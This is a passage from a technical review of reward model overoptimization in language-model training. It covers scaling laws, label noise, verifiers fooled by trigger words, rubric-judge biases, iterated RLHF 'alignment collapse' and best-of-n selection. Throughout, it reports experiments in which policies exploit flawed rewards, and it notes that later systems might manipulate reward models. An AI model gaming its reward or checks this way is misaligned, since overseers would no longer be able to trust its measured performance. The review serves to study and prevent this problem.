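4. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the average of $Z$ is at most $\log(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This has the same form as the KL bound, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$.

Choosing the best $t$ in each case and keeping the smaller limit gives

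$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 averages 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen dataset can achieve this kind of growth. They compare every pair within a set of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then outputs the highest-ranked response from a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget. When $M$ and $K$ are both large, the gain is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper limit.

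From this, they recommend setting the KL budget at about $\log(pM)$. However, $p$ is an abstract measure of how much one prompt's data reveal about another, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. With $M=300{,}000$ comparisons, $p=1$ gives a budget of 12.6 nats and $p=0.001$ gives 5.7. Under best-of-n, these budgets correspond to about 800,000 and 800 samples per prompt. The recommendation also assumes that the policy uses its divergence efficiently, which PPO does not.

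### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and generated 600 responses to each. The gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts.

These peaks showed diminishing returns to data and closely fitted a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$. $R^2$, the share of variation a curve explains, ranged from 0.95 to 0.99 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, it was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for a straight line in $M$.

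The evidence for the square root is weaker. In the same setting, a curve in plain $\log M$ had an $R^2$ of 0.990, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the proposed law did. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. With clean labels, however, the square root fitted the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

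If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by about 25%, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises from 2.83 to 3.55. This figure is not universal, since the fitted curves also have a constant term and the theoretical limit depends on $p$. With $p=0.01$, the same increase in data raises the limit by 45%. Both improvements are small for a hundred times more data.

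The theorem limits how high the peak can be but does not cover the decline after it. Instead of training a policy, the team tested best-of-n and a method that gives higher-scoring responses more weight within a fixed pool of samples, which imitates an ideal form of RL with a KL penalty. A policy trained by PPO can move to outputs that would almost never appear in such a pool. No humans labelled the data, so the law still needs testing on human preferences.

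The number of prompts grew with $M$. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may have come from the wider range of subjects, and a developer who gathers more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. The number of training steps also grew. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest training set allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. The earlier experiment with repeated passes suggests that steps alone don't explain the gain, but it covered only 2,000 to 8,000 comparisons.

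### Random errors in the labels

People often disagree about which of two outputs is better. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%, which is why they flipped a quarter of their labels.

Random flips do surprisingly little harm to a reward model's accuracy, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that labellers would prefer output A to output B with probability $P$, and that a share $q$ of the labels then gets flipped. The probability that the recorded label favours A becomes

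$$P(1-q) + (1-P)q = \tfrac12 + (1-2q)\left(P-\tfrac12\right).$$

If a fraction $q$ of the labels is flipped at random, the preference rate in the labels stays on the same side of 50% as the true rate $P$, as long as $q$ is below one half. With enough data, the reward model will still rank the outputs correctly, but with less confidence. At $q=0.25$, for example, a 90% preference appears in the labels as a 70% preference. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that, in practice, flipping up to about 30% of the labels had little effect on the reward model's accuracy and mainly changed its confidence.

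Noise makes each label less informative. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves the signal, so judging a closely matched pair equally well takes about four times as many comparisons. If noise had no other effect, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law would predict only a small change in the peak, because cutting 300,000 comparisons to the equivalent of 75,000 lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 6%.

The noisy-label experiment by Aouad and colleagues is consistent with this view. They sampled each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The peak still rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although the fit was a little looser ($R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.96). They suggest that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

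Coste and colleagues found a more serious effect with fewer wrong labels. Overoptimization became visible in their best-of-n runs only once they had flipped labels, so the noise appears to have moved the peak in true quality into the range they tested. They mention that label-noise tests in *AlpacaFarm* (2023) had similar results. Noise also made the five reward models' scores differ more from the start, even though all five had trained on the same labels. Under best-of-n, averaging the scores prevented overoptimization with clean labels but not with noisy ones. More conservative ways of combining the scores prevented it in both cases.

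Differences in label noise and training length could explain the contrast between the experiments. Under the Bradley–Terry model, wrong labels fall mostly on pairs that are nearly equal in quality. A pair gets the wrong label 48% of the time if its gold scores differ by 0.1, but only 5% of the time if they differ by 3. Coste and colleagues flipped labels regardless of the difference, so their reward models also learned from pairs in which a much worse answer had won. Coste and colleagues also trained for five passes over the data, while Aouad and colleagues trained for one, and repeated passes give a network more chance to memorize wrong labels. Neither team varied these factors separately.

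Real labelling errors probably resemble Bradley–Terry noise more than uniform random flips. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts than on clear ones. A uniform 25% flip rate is therefore a harsher test than 25% disagreement between people, although people can also be confidently wrong about pairs that differ greatly in quality.

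Recent studies that vary the amount of noise more finely have mostly measured accuracy, which does not show where gold reward would peak. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* covers flip rates from 10% to 40% and reports that, at 40%, its method improved on an ordinary reward model by up to 16.7%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomizing 25% of the labels lowered average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%.

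*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) gives a reason for caution about such measurements. It examined reward learning outside language models, with a simulated user who sometimes chose the wrong option. Compared with a reward function trained without these errors, the one trained with them was closer to the true reward on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on the data produced by the optimized policy. Adding more noisy preference data also appeared to make matters worse, contrary to the idea that errors average out.

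### Errors that a policy can exploit

A policy can learn to exploit a systematic error in the reward, such as a preference for long answers, but not a random error, because random errors favour no particular kind of output. The clearest experiments on this difference train policies with automatic verifiers, programs that mark a solution right or wrong, because researchers can add errors of a known kind.

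*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes runs in which the verifier accepted wrong solutions that contained a trigger, such as the word "python". When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and one policy that had started to collapse began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This is probably because, once the policy can solve more than half of the problems, solving them earns more reward than a trigger that works half the time.

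*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, concludes that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce the errors. Random errors mostly delay learning, though with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty they can also lower the final result. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger do gradual or limited damage. The review describes the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere.

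The overall error rate also doesn't show whether a verifier more often accepts wrong solutions or rejects right ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a verifier by $J$, one minus the sum of the rates of these two errors. A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects no right ones has $J=0.7$, as does one that rejects 30% of right solutions and accepts no wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, at the same $J$, accepting wrong solutions does more harm than rejecting right ones.

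Not every systematic error leads to overoptimization. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by giving an AI judge one known bias at a time and using the unbiased judge's score as the gold reward. On both datasets tested, biases towards certain words and towards self-praise made proxy reward climb while gold reward fell or levelled off. A bias towards a certain tone had no such effect on one dataset, and a bias towards certain formatting had none on the other.

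Despite these results, random errors in preference labels can do harm, because they can become systematic errors in the reward model. A verifier with random errors errs independently each time it scores an answer, so a policy that repeats a wrongly rewarded answer will not keep being rewarded for it. A reward model learns from its noisy labels once and then stays fixed. If a few wrong labels lead it to overrate some kind of answer, it will do so every time, and the policy can learn to produce that kind of answer. This may be why label noise made overoptimization easier to see in the experiment by Coste and colleagues.

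More preference data can reduce the effect of random labelling errors, but it cannot correct a bias that the labellers share. The experiments that used gold models to study reward model size and data quantity could not measure how much harm such a bias does.

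## Larger policies, repeated training rounds and longer runs

A better reward model lets a policy train further before true quality peaks. Developers also train larger policies, repeat training with fresh preferences, and run training for longer. Any of these changes could make true quality start to fall sooner, and researchers have measured their effects less thoroughly than the effect of reward model size.

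### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and optimized both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too, although one might expect the larger policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less before its peak. A second comparison, with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, gave similar results.

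The team tentatively explained this by noting that RL with a KL penalty is mathematically similar to Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy may be a more accurate prior, meaning a better model of how people write, while the evidence stays the same.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand, each paired with a known true reward, and varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. With five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents grew. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at some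 size, which the team called a phase transition.

Such a transition occurred in a traffic task where the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents merged their cars and slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway keep moving. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the stopped cars never arrived.

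In the epidemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of strain. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it had a political cost.

Size did not always do harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on.)

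Pan and colleagues varied capability in other ways, each in one setting. Finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed roughly constant. More accurate information about infections lowered true reward slightly.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. Pan and colleagues plotted reward against parameter count, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. A larger agent may end up with lower true reward because it has moved further along much the same curve, and a comparison at equal divergence would not show this. In the language model runs, though, the larger policy had moved less far from its starting point after the same number of steps.

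Another difference is that both language policies could already write fluent answers before optimization began, while the simulated agents had to learn their tasks from the proxy. The smaller agents may never have found the damaging strategy. The kind of flaw may also matter, because a hand-written proxy contains one deliberate gap between the reward and the goal, while a learned reward model probably has many small, irregular errors, and even a modest policy may find enough of them. Neither experiment tests these explanations separately.

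Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak AI verifier, which checked medical answers against written criteria. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected. This share started near 39% for all three policies and rose by about 25 percentage points.

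The larger policies nevertheless reached higher rewards from the panel, while the verifier's rewards ended at similar levels across policy sizes. The final gap between the two rewards was therefore smaller for the larger policies. The panel's reward peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. Step 400 was the largest policy's last checkpoint, so its run shows no downturn. Each size was run only once, so the later peak could be chance.

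Both language model comparisons suggest that a larger policy writes better answers without exploiting a fixed reward much faster. But each comparison covers only about a fivefold range of sizes, far less than the simulated settings do, so a phase transition could easily lie outside the range tested.

### The predicted gain from repeated rounds

Many developers collect new preferences on the optimized policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate what this should achieve. Suppose that a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers $d/k$ and gains

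$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right).$$

Multiplying by $k$ and expanding the logarithm gives the total,

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

A single run over the same distance gains $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, so the benefit of splitting it into rounds is $\beta d\log k$.

The derivation assumes that the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so that $k$ rounds of length $d/k$ leave the policy at distance $d$ from where it began. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew in their runs, and expected the result to fail above some number of rounds.

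With the made-up coefficients from the earlier RL example, $\alpha=0.55$ and $\beta=0.2$, the predicted gain from repeated rounds soon becomes implausible. A single run peaks at a distance of 5.75 with a gain of 1.15 standard deviations. Splitting that distance into four rounds adds $0.2\times5.75\times\log 4=1.6$, for a total of 2.75. If a developer instead ran every round to its own peak, each would add another 1.15, and the total would grow without limit.

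| Rounds | Gain with total distance fixed at 5.75 | Gain with every round run to its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 11.5 |

If gold scores follow a normal distribution, about one in 480,000 of the initial policy's answers is at least 4.6 standard deviations above average. After four rounds, a typical answer would be that good. After ten, typical answers would be better than anything the initial policy could realistically produce.

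The main problem is the assumption that the coefficients are constant, which implies that a policy that has already improved a lot can improve again just as easily. The comparison of policy sizes suggests otherwise, since the policy that started with better answers gained less. The formula also overestimates the gain from short rounds, because each new round restarts on the steep early part of the curve, where the formula fails.

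### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four training rounds on AlpacaFarm with the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their proxies had 70 million. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy on the labels. They then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

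Repeated training rounds reduced overoptimization. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and became negative. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the initial policy in every round kept positive gold rewards even at high divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth in every configuration.

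Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage probably comes from the amount of data, because the pooled proxy in round four had four times as much as the first proxy. Fresh data also helped apart from quantity, since proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions held up much better against optimization than the first proxy, with no more data. A proxy trained on an equally large pool of answers from the initial policy alone would have separated the two effects more cleanly, but the team did not report one.

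Combining old and new reward models was less effective than pooling data. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or parameters of all the proxies did no better than using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched pooling data by round four.

Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from, and restarting from the initial policy was most reliable. Policies that carried on from the previous round had to recover from earlier overoptimization and often failed. They overoptimized again in round two, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which left later rounds little to select from. Starting from a blend of old and new policy parameters gave steady improvement on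 average, but did not recover the runs that had severely overoptimized.

The predicted gain of $\beta d\log k$ assumes that each round continues from the last, but the configuration closest to that assumption performed worst. This result is not a strict test of the prediction, which divides a fixed distance into shorter rounds, because Wolf and colleagues gave every round its full 6,000 steps. The policy might have continued safely from one round to the next if each round had stopped near its peak.

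Repeated rounds are also not generally guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it leaves it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that retraining converges to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO does not generally meet that condition.

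### When retraining reinforces an error

The policy produces the outputs on which the next reward model trains, so it can influence its own future rewards. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting. An output earns its current score $r(x,y)$, but it also shifts the parameters of the next reward model. A policy that planned ahead would therefore maximize

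$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\; I(x,y)\rangle.$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the shift in the reward model's parameters when this output gets slightly more weight in training, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the policy's average reward fastest. The second term measures how much the output raises or lowers future rewards.

Their simplest case shows the sign of that term. If the reward model fits true quality $U$ by minimizing half the squared error, the term equals

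$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\;\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla r(x,y),$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the reward model's loss and $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the output's score with respect to the reward model's parameters. Suppose that the reward model overrates an output, and that marking it down would also lower the policy's average reward. The term is then negative. A policy that planned ahead would avoid such outputs, knowing that retraining will correct their scores.

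PPO leaves this term out and treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then concentrates on overrated outputs, and that retraining the reward model on those outputs can reinforce its errors. They call this alignment collapse. In their small-scale experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true quality, which partly explains how honest labels on bad outputs could make it worse.

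They report that adding an approximation of the missing term as a penalty prevented collapse in small controlled settings and in a pipeline built on the language model Llama-3.2-1B. Their theory assumes that each dataset has a single best-fitting reward model, which is not true of neural networks in general. Wolf and colleagues saw no collapse when they restarted the policy every round, even with proxy reward models trained only on the latest data. Restarting the policy and pooling data both limit how much one round's exploits can shape the next round's reward model, and may be enough to prevent collapse in many cases.

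### Longer runs

In the unpenalized runs by Gao and colleagues, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as it would if successive updates moved the policy in much the same direction. For small changes, KL divergence is proportional to the square of the change in the parameters, and updates in the same direction make that change grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the updates pointed in unrelated directions, KL divergence would grow only in proportion to the number of steps.

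A run twice as long as the best one therefore ends at twice the peak distance, where it keeps 61% of the peak gain under the RL formula. This prediction is very sensitive to how fast the divergence grows.

| KL divergence grows with | Distance after twice the best number of steps | Share of peak gain left |
|---|---|---|
| steps | 1.41 d* | 92% |
| steps squared | 2 d* | 61% |
| steps cubed | 2.83 d* | −11% |

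The fits by Gao and colleagues do not establish the 61% figure. It depends on both the fitted curve and the quadratic growth continuing to hold well beyond the peak, and the team observed both in only one set-up. A test would continue many runs to twice their best length, which is hardest with good reward models because they take longest to peak. The gold model would also have to score strange text reliably. The prediction applies only to runs without a KL penalty.

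The rubric experiment allows a rough comparison with the RL formula. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their 7-billion-parameter medical policy on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Under the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. The RL formula, applied naively to a run 2.25 times as long as the best one, predicts a loss of 57%. This difference doesn't refute the formula, because the run used a small KL penalty, a different RL algorithm and a verifier in place of a reward model. Under the stronger verifier, the score stayed at or near its highest level until the end.

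Whether quality turns down at all during a long run can depend on how often the policy makes exploitable errors at the start. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$, and its rate of change is

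$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot marks the rate of change during training. Correctness falls when the second part exceeds the first, meaning that the shift towards accepted errors outweighs the rise in acceptance. Late in a run $p$ is close to 1 and can hardly rise further, so almost any continued growth in $q$ lowers correctness.

Two effects drive $q$. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so their influence grows as they become more common. Second, learning to give correct answers rather than rejected ones can make these errors either more or less likely. If it reduces their likelihood strongly enough, it can stop them from spreading.

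Moya and colleagues simulated simple policies, varying the share of accepted answers that were initially wrong. At 50%, correctness declined from the start. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10% it was still rising when the simulation stopped.

They also trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace sequences of digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong. Before RL, they had taught the model a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of RL, the unchanged verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The team built the task to be easy to exploit, so the result shows how much a policy can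 exploit a fixed flaw but is little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### Extrapolating to frontier models

Using these curves to decide when to stop training a frontier model would mean extrapolating well beyond the original measurements, which only went up to 6 billion parameters for the policy and 3 billion for the proxy reward model.

Such an extrapolation must assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ either stay constant or follow a known trend as the policy, prompts and training algorithm change. The evidence for a trend covers only reward model size, under one set of conditions. Even a modest drift in the coefficients would make the recommended stopping point wrong.

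It also has to assume that the policy finds no new kind of strategy. In the motorway task, nothing in the smaller agents' behaviour suggested that larger ones would stop their cars, and a smooth curve fitted to the smaller agents would not have predicted the drop. Pan and colleagues conclude that extending visible trends will not catch every case. Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating from their scaling laws, which might break down if policies become capable of actively manipulating the reward model. They did not think their own policies could do this, but considered it plausible that later systems could.

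The formulas also assume that the reward model stays fixed throughout the run. Retraining it partway through changes the curve, and the only available rule for adding up the rounds soon predicts implausible gains.

In the theoretical paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a fixed objective becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, imperfect goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe while still producing valuable results.

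This resembles the rise and fall of gold reward, with capability in place of KL divergence. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. How much the argument matters in practice depends on whether real deployments meet its conditions, which experiments with small policies and gold reward models cannot show. It is also about fixed objectives, so it applies most directly to developers who keep optimizing against a reward they no longer revise.

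## Choosing the best of many samples at inference time

Best-of-n sampling can overoptimize even though it never changes the policy's parameters. The more samples it draws, the more likely one of them is a rare output that the reward model scores too highly.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the initial policy's outputs is poor but gets a higher proxy score than any good output. Best-of-n returns such an output whenever it draws one. The chance of drawing at least one in $n$ samples is $1-0.999^n$, which is 1% at $n=10$, 10% at $n=100$ and 63% at $n=1{,}000$. This reward model would look accurate on ordinary samples, because it misjudges so few of them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

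### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

The formula given earlier for computing a whole best-of-n curve from one pool of $N$ outputs comes from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). It gives the same result as taking every subset of $n$ outputs, selecting the one with the highest proxy score in each, and averaging the gold scores of the selected outputs.

A pool of three outputs can show the estimated gold score rising and then falling as $n$ grows. Suppose the outputs have gold scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, in order of rising proxy score. For $n=1$, the estimate is their average, 0.5. For $n=2$, the pair without the output with the highest proxy score yields 0.9 and the other two pairs yield 0.4, for an average of 0.57. For $n=3$, the output with the highest proxy score is always selected, so the estimate is 0.4.

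The top-scored output has a weight of $n/N$ in the estimate, where $N$ is the number of outputs in the pool. When $n$ is half of $N$, half of the estimate for a prompt therefore depends on one output. This makes a best-of-n curve least reliable at the largest values of $n$, where only averaging over many prompts reduces the noise.

### When gold reward rises, falls or does both

Khalaf and colleagues analyse the shape of the curve by ranking outputs by proxy score. Let $u$ be an output's percentile in that ranking, from 0 to 1, and let $r(u)$ be the average gold reward at that percentile. The percentile of the output that best-of-n picks has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the average gold reward is

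$$G(n)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du .$$

In their illustration, $r(u)$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. Gold reward climbs through most of the ranking, reaches its maximum of 1 at the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. The integral is proportional to $n/\big((n+12)(n+13)\big)$.

| Samples per prompt, n | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 156 | 0.19 |
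| 1,000 | 0.03 |

The peak is at 12 or 13 samples, and by 156 samples the whole gain has gone.

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes, according to the slope of $r(u)$ at the two ends of the ranking.

| Slope at the lowest proxy scores | Slope at the highest proxy scores | Gold reward as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Up or flat | Up or flat | Rises throughout |
| Up | Down | Rises, then falls |
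| Down | Up | Falls, then rises |
| Down or flat | Down or flat | Falls at once |

They also state, too strongly, that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward. If gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles and above the 99.99th, and 0 everywhere else, its average is 0.49 at $n=1$, 0.92 at $n=5$, 0.06 at $n=500$ and 0.63 at $n=10{,}000$, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with $n$.

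The slope at the low end is also a poor predictor of how gold reward changes at first. In their own illustration, the slope is zero at the low end and negative at the high end. That would count as an immediate decline in the table, although gold reward more than triples by $n=12$.

Integrating by parts and differentiating gives a better guide:

$$\frac{dG}{dn}=\int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\log u)\,u^{n}\,du .$$

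The weight on each slope $r'(u)$ is positive and shifts towards the top of the ranking as $n$ grows. The effect of an extra sample therefore depends on the broad trend of $r(u)$ when $n$ is small, and only on the top of the ranking when $n$ is large. Going from one sample to two raises average gold reward exactly when gold reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated among the initial policy's outputs. The curve of average gold reward against $n$ cannot change direction more often than $r(u)$ does, so a single peak is the natural result when a reward model ranks most outputs sensibly and fails only on the highest-scored ones.

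### Choosing n

HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues propose for choosing $n$, needs a set of outputs with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, finds the $n$ at which $dG/dn$ is zero, and rounds it to a whole number. Because this calibration happens only once, the gold scores could come from a judge that is too expensive to run on every output. A developer could instead use the same scores to compute the whole curve by the subset method and pick the $n$ at its highest point. This is safer if the curve turns more than once, because the slope is also zero at a trough.

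Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on the public data from Coste and colleagues, which has 12,600 answers to each prompt, with the AlpacaFarm reward model as gold. Their proxies had 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs gold reward rose and then fell even with clean labels, which Coste and colleagues had found difficult to observe. The decline was more pronounced with 25% of the labels flipped, and more apparent with less training data. In other runs gold reward fell from the start, so the best choice was to draw a single sample. In still others it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large $n$, which Khalaf and colleagues do not explain. Some of these late rises may be chance, because the estimates there depend on the fewest outputs.

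### Errors that do no harm

A reward model can give every output the wrong score without causing true quality to decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. The constant does not change the ranking, so best-of-$n$ picks the output with the highest gold reward in the pool. Adding another sample can never lower that maximum, so the average gold reward of the chosen output cannot fall as $n$ grows.

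Errors that preserve the ranking of answers, such as adding a constant to every score or doubling every score, do not change which answer best-of-n picks. The constant can even differ between prompts, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. But an extra point for long answers alone can move a worse answer above a better one. A large gap between proxy and gold reward is therefore evidence of a coming decline only if the gap varies between competing answers.

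### How much an imperfect reward model can cost

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the proxy's average error over the outputs that best-of-n chooses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error over the initial policy's outputs. Best-of-n draws $n$ samples, so it can make an output at most $n$ times as probable as it was under the initial policy. The mean squared error over the chosen outputs is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$.

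Their full result compares best-of-n with a target policy that earns a high gold reward. Up to a constant factor, and once $n$ is large enough, the shortfall in gold reward is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{n},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the average, over the target policy's outputs, of how many times more probable they are under the target policy than under the initial one. The left-hand part shrinks as a good answer becomes likelier to be in the pool, while the right-hand part grows with the risk of picking an overrated one.

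Ignoring the logarithm, the best $n$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ and the limit at that point to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. With one-eighth of the error, the best $n$ would be four times as large and the limit a quarter as large. Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases best-of-n does this badly for every $n$, although a better method could achieve a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon$.

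This limit describes the worst case, so it is a poor predictor of how any particular reward model will behave. If a reward model is off by the same 0.1 on every response, then $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the limit grows with $n$, but true quality does not decline. Tasks with right and wrong answers are also easier than the worst case. If a policy solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, the chance that 23 samples contain no right answer is only 0.6%. More samples can hardly help after that, and each one may be a wrong answer that the reward model prefers. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is close to optimal on such tasks.

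### Softer ways to choose

Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) introduced soft best-of-n in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*. The method also draws $n$ outputs, but picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the output's proxy score. Setting $\lambda=0$ makes every output equally likely, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n.

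Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that for rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ the KL divergence from the initial policy is at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda R_{\max}}} .$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches but never exceeds $\lambda R_{\max}$. With $\lambda R_{\max}=3$, the policy stays within 3 nats no matter how many samples it draws, while the formula for ordinary best-of-n passes 3 nats at 54 samples.

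When $\lambda$ is small, the method often passes over the best answer. In the upper bound that Aminian and colleagues derive for the shortfall, the part due to these misses shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ grows. The part due to the proxy's errors grows with $\lambda$. It depends on roughly the average error when $\lambda$ is small, and on the largest error for any output when $\lambda$ is very large. An intermediate $\lambda$ can therefore give a smaller bound than ordinary best-of-n when the proxy is poor. A smaller bound does not prove a smaller shortfall, so the case for soft selection also needs experiments.

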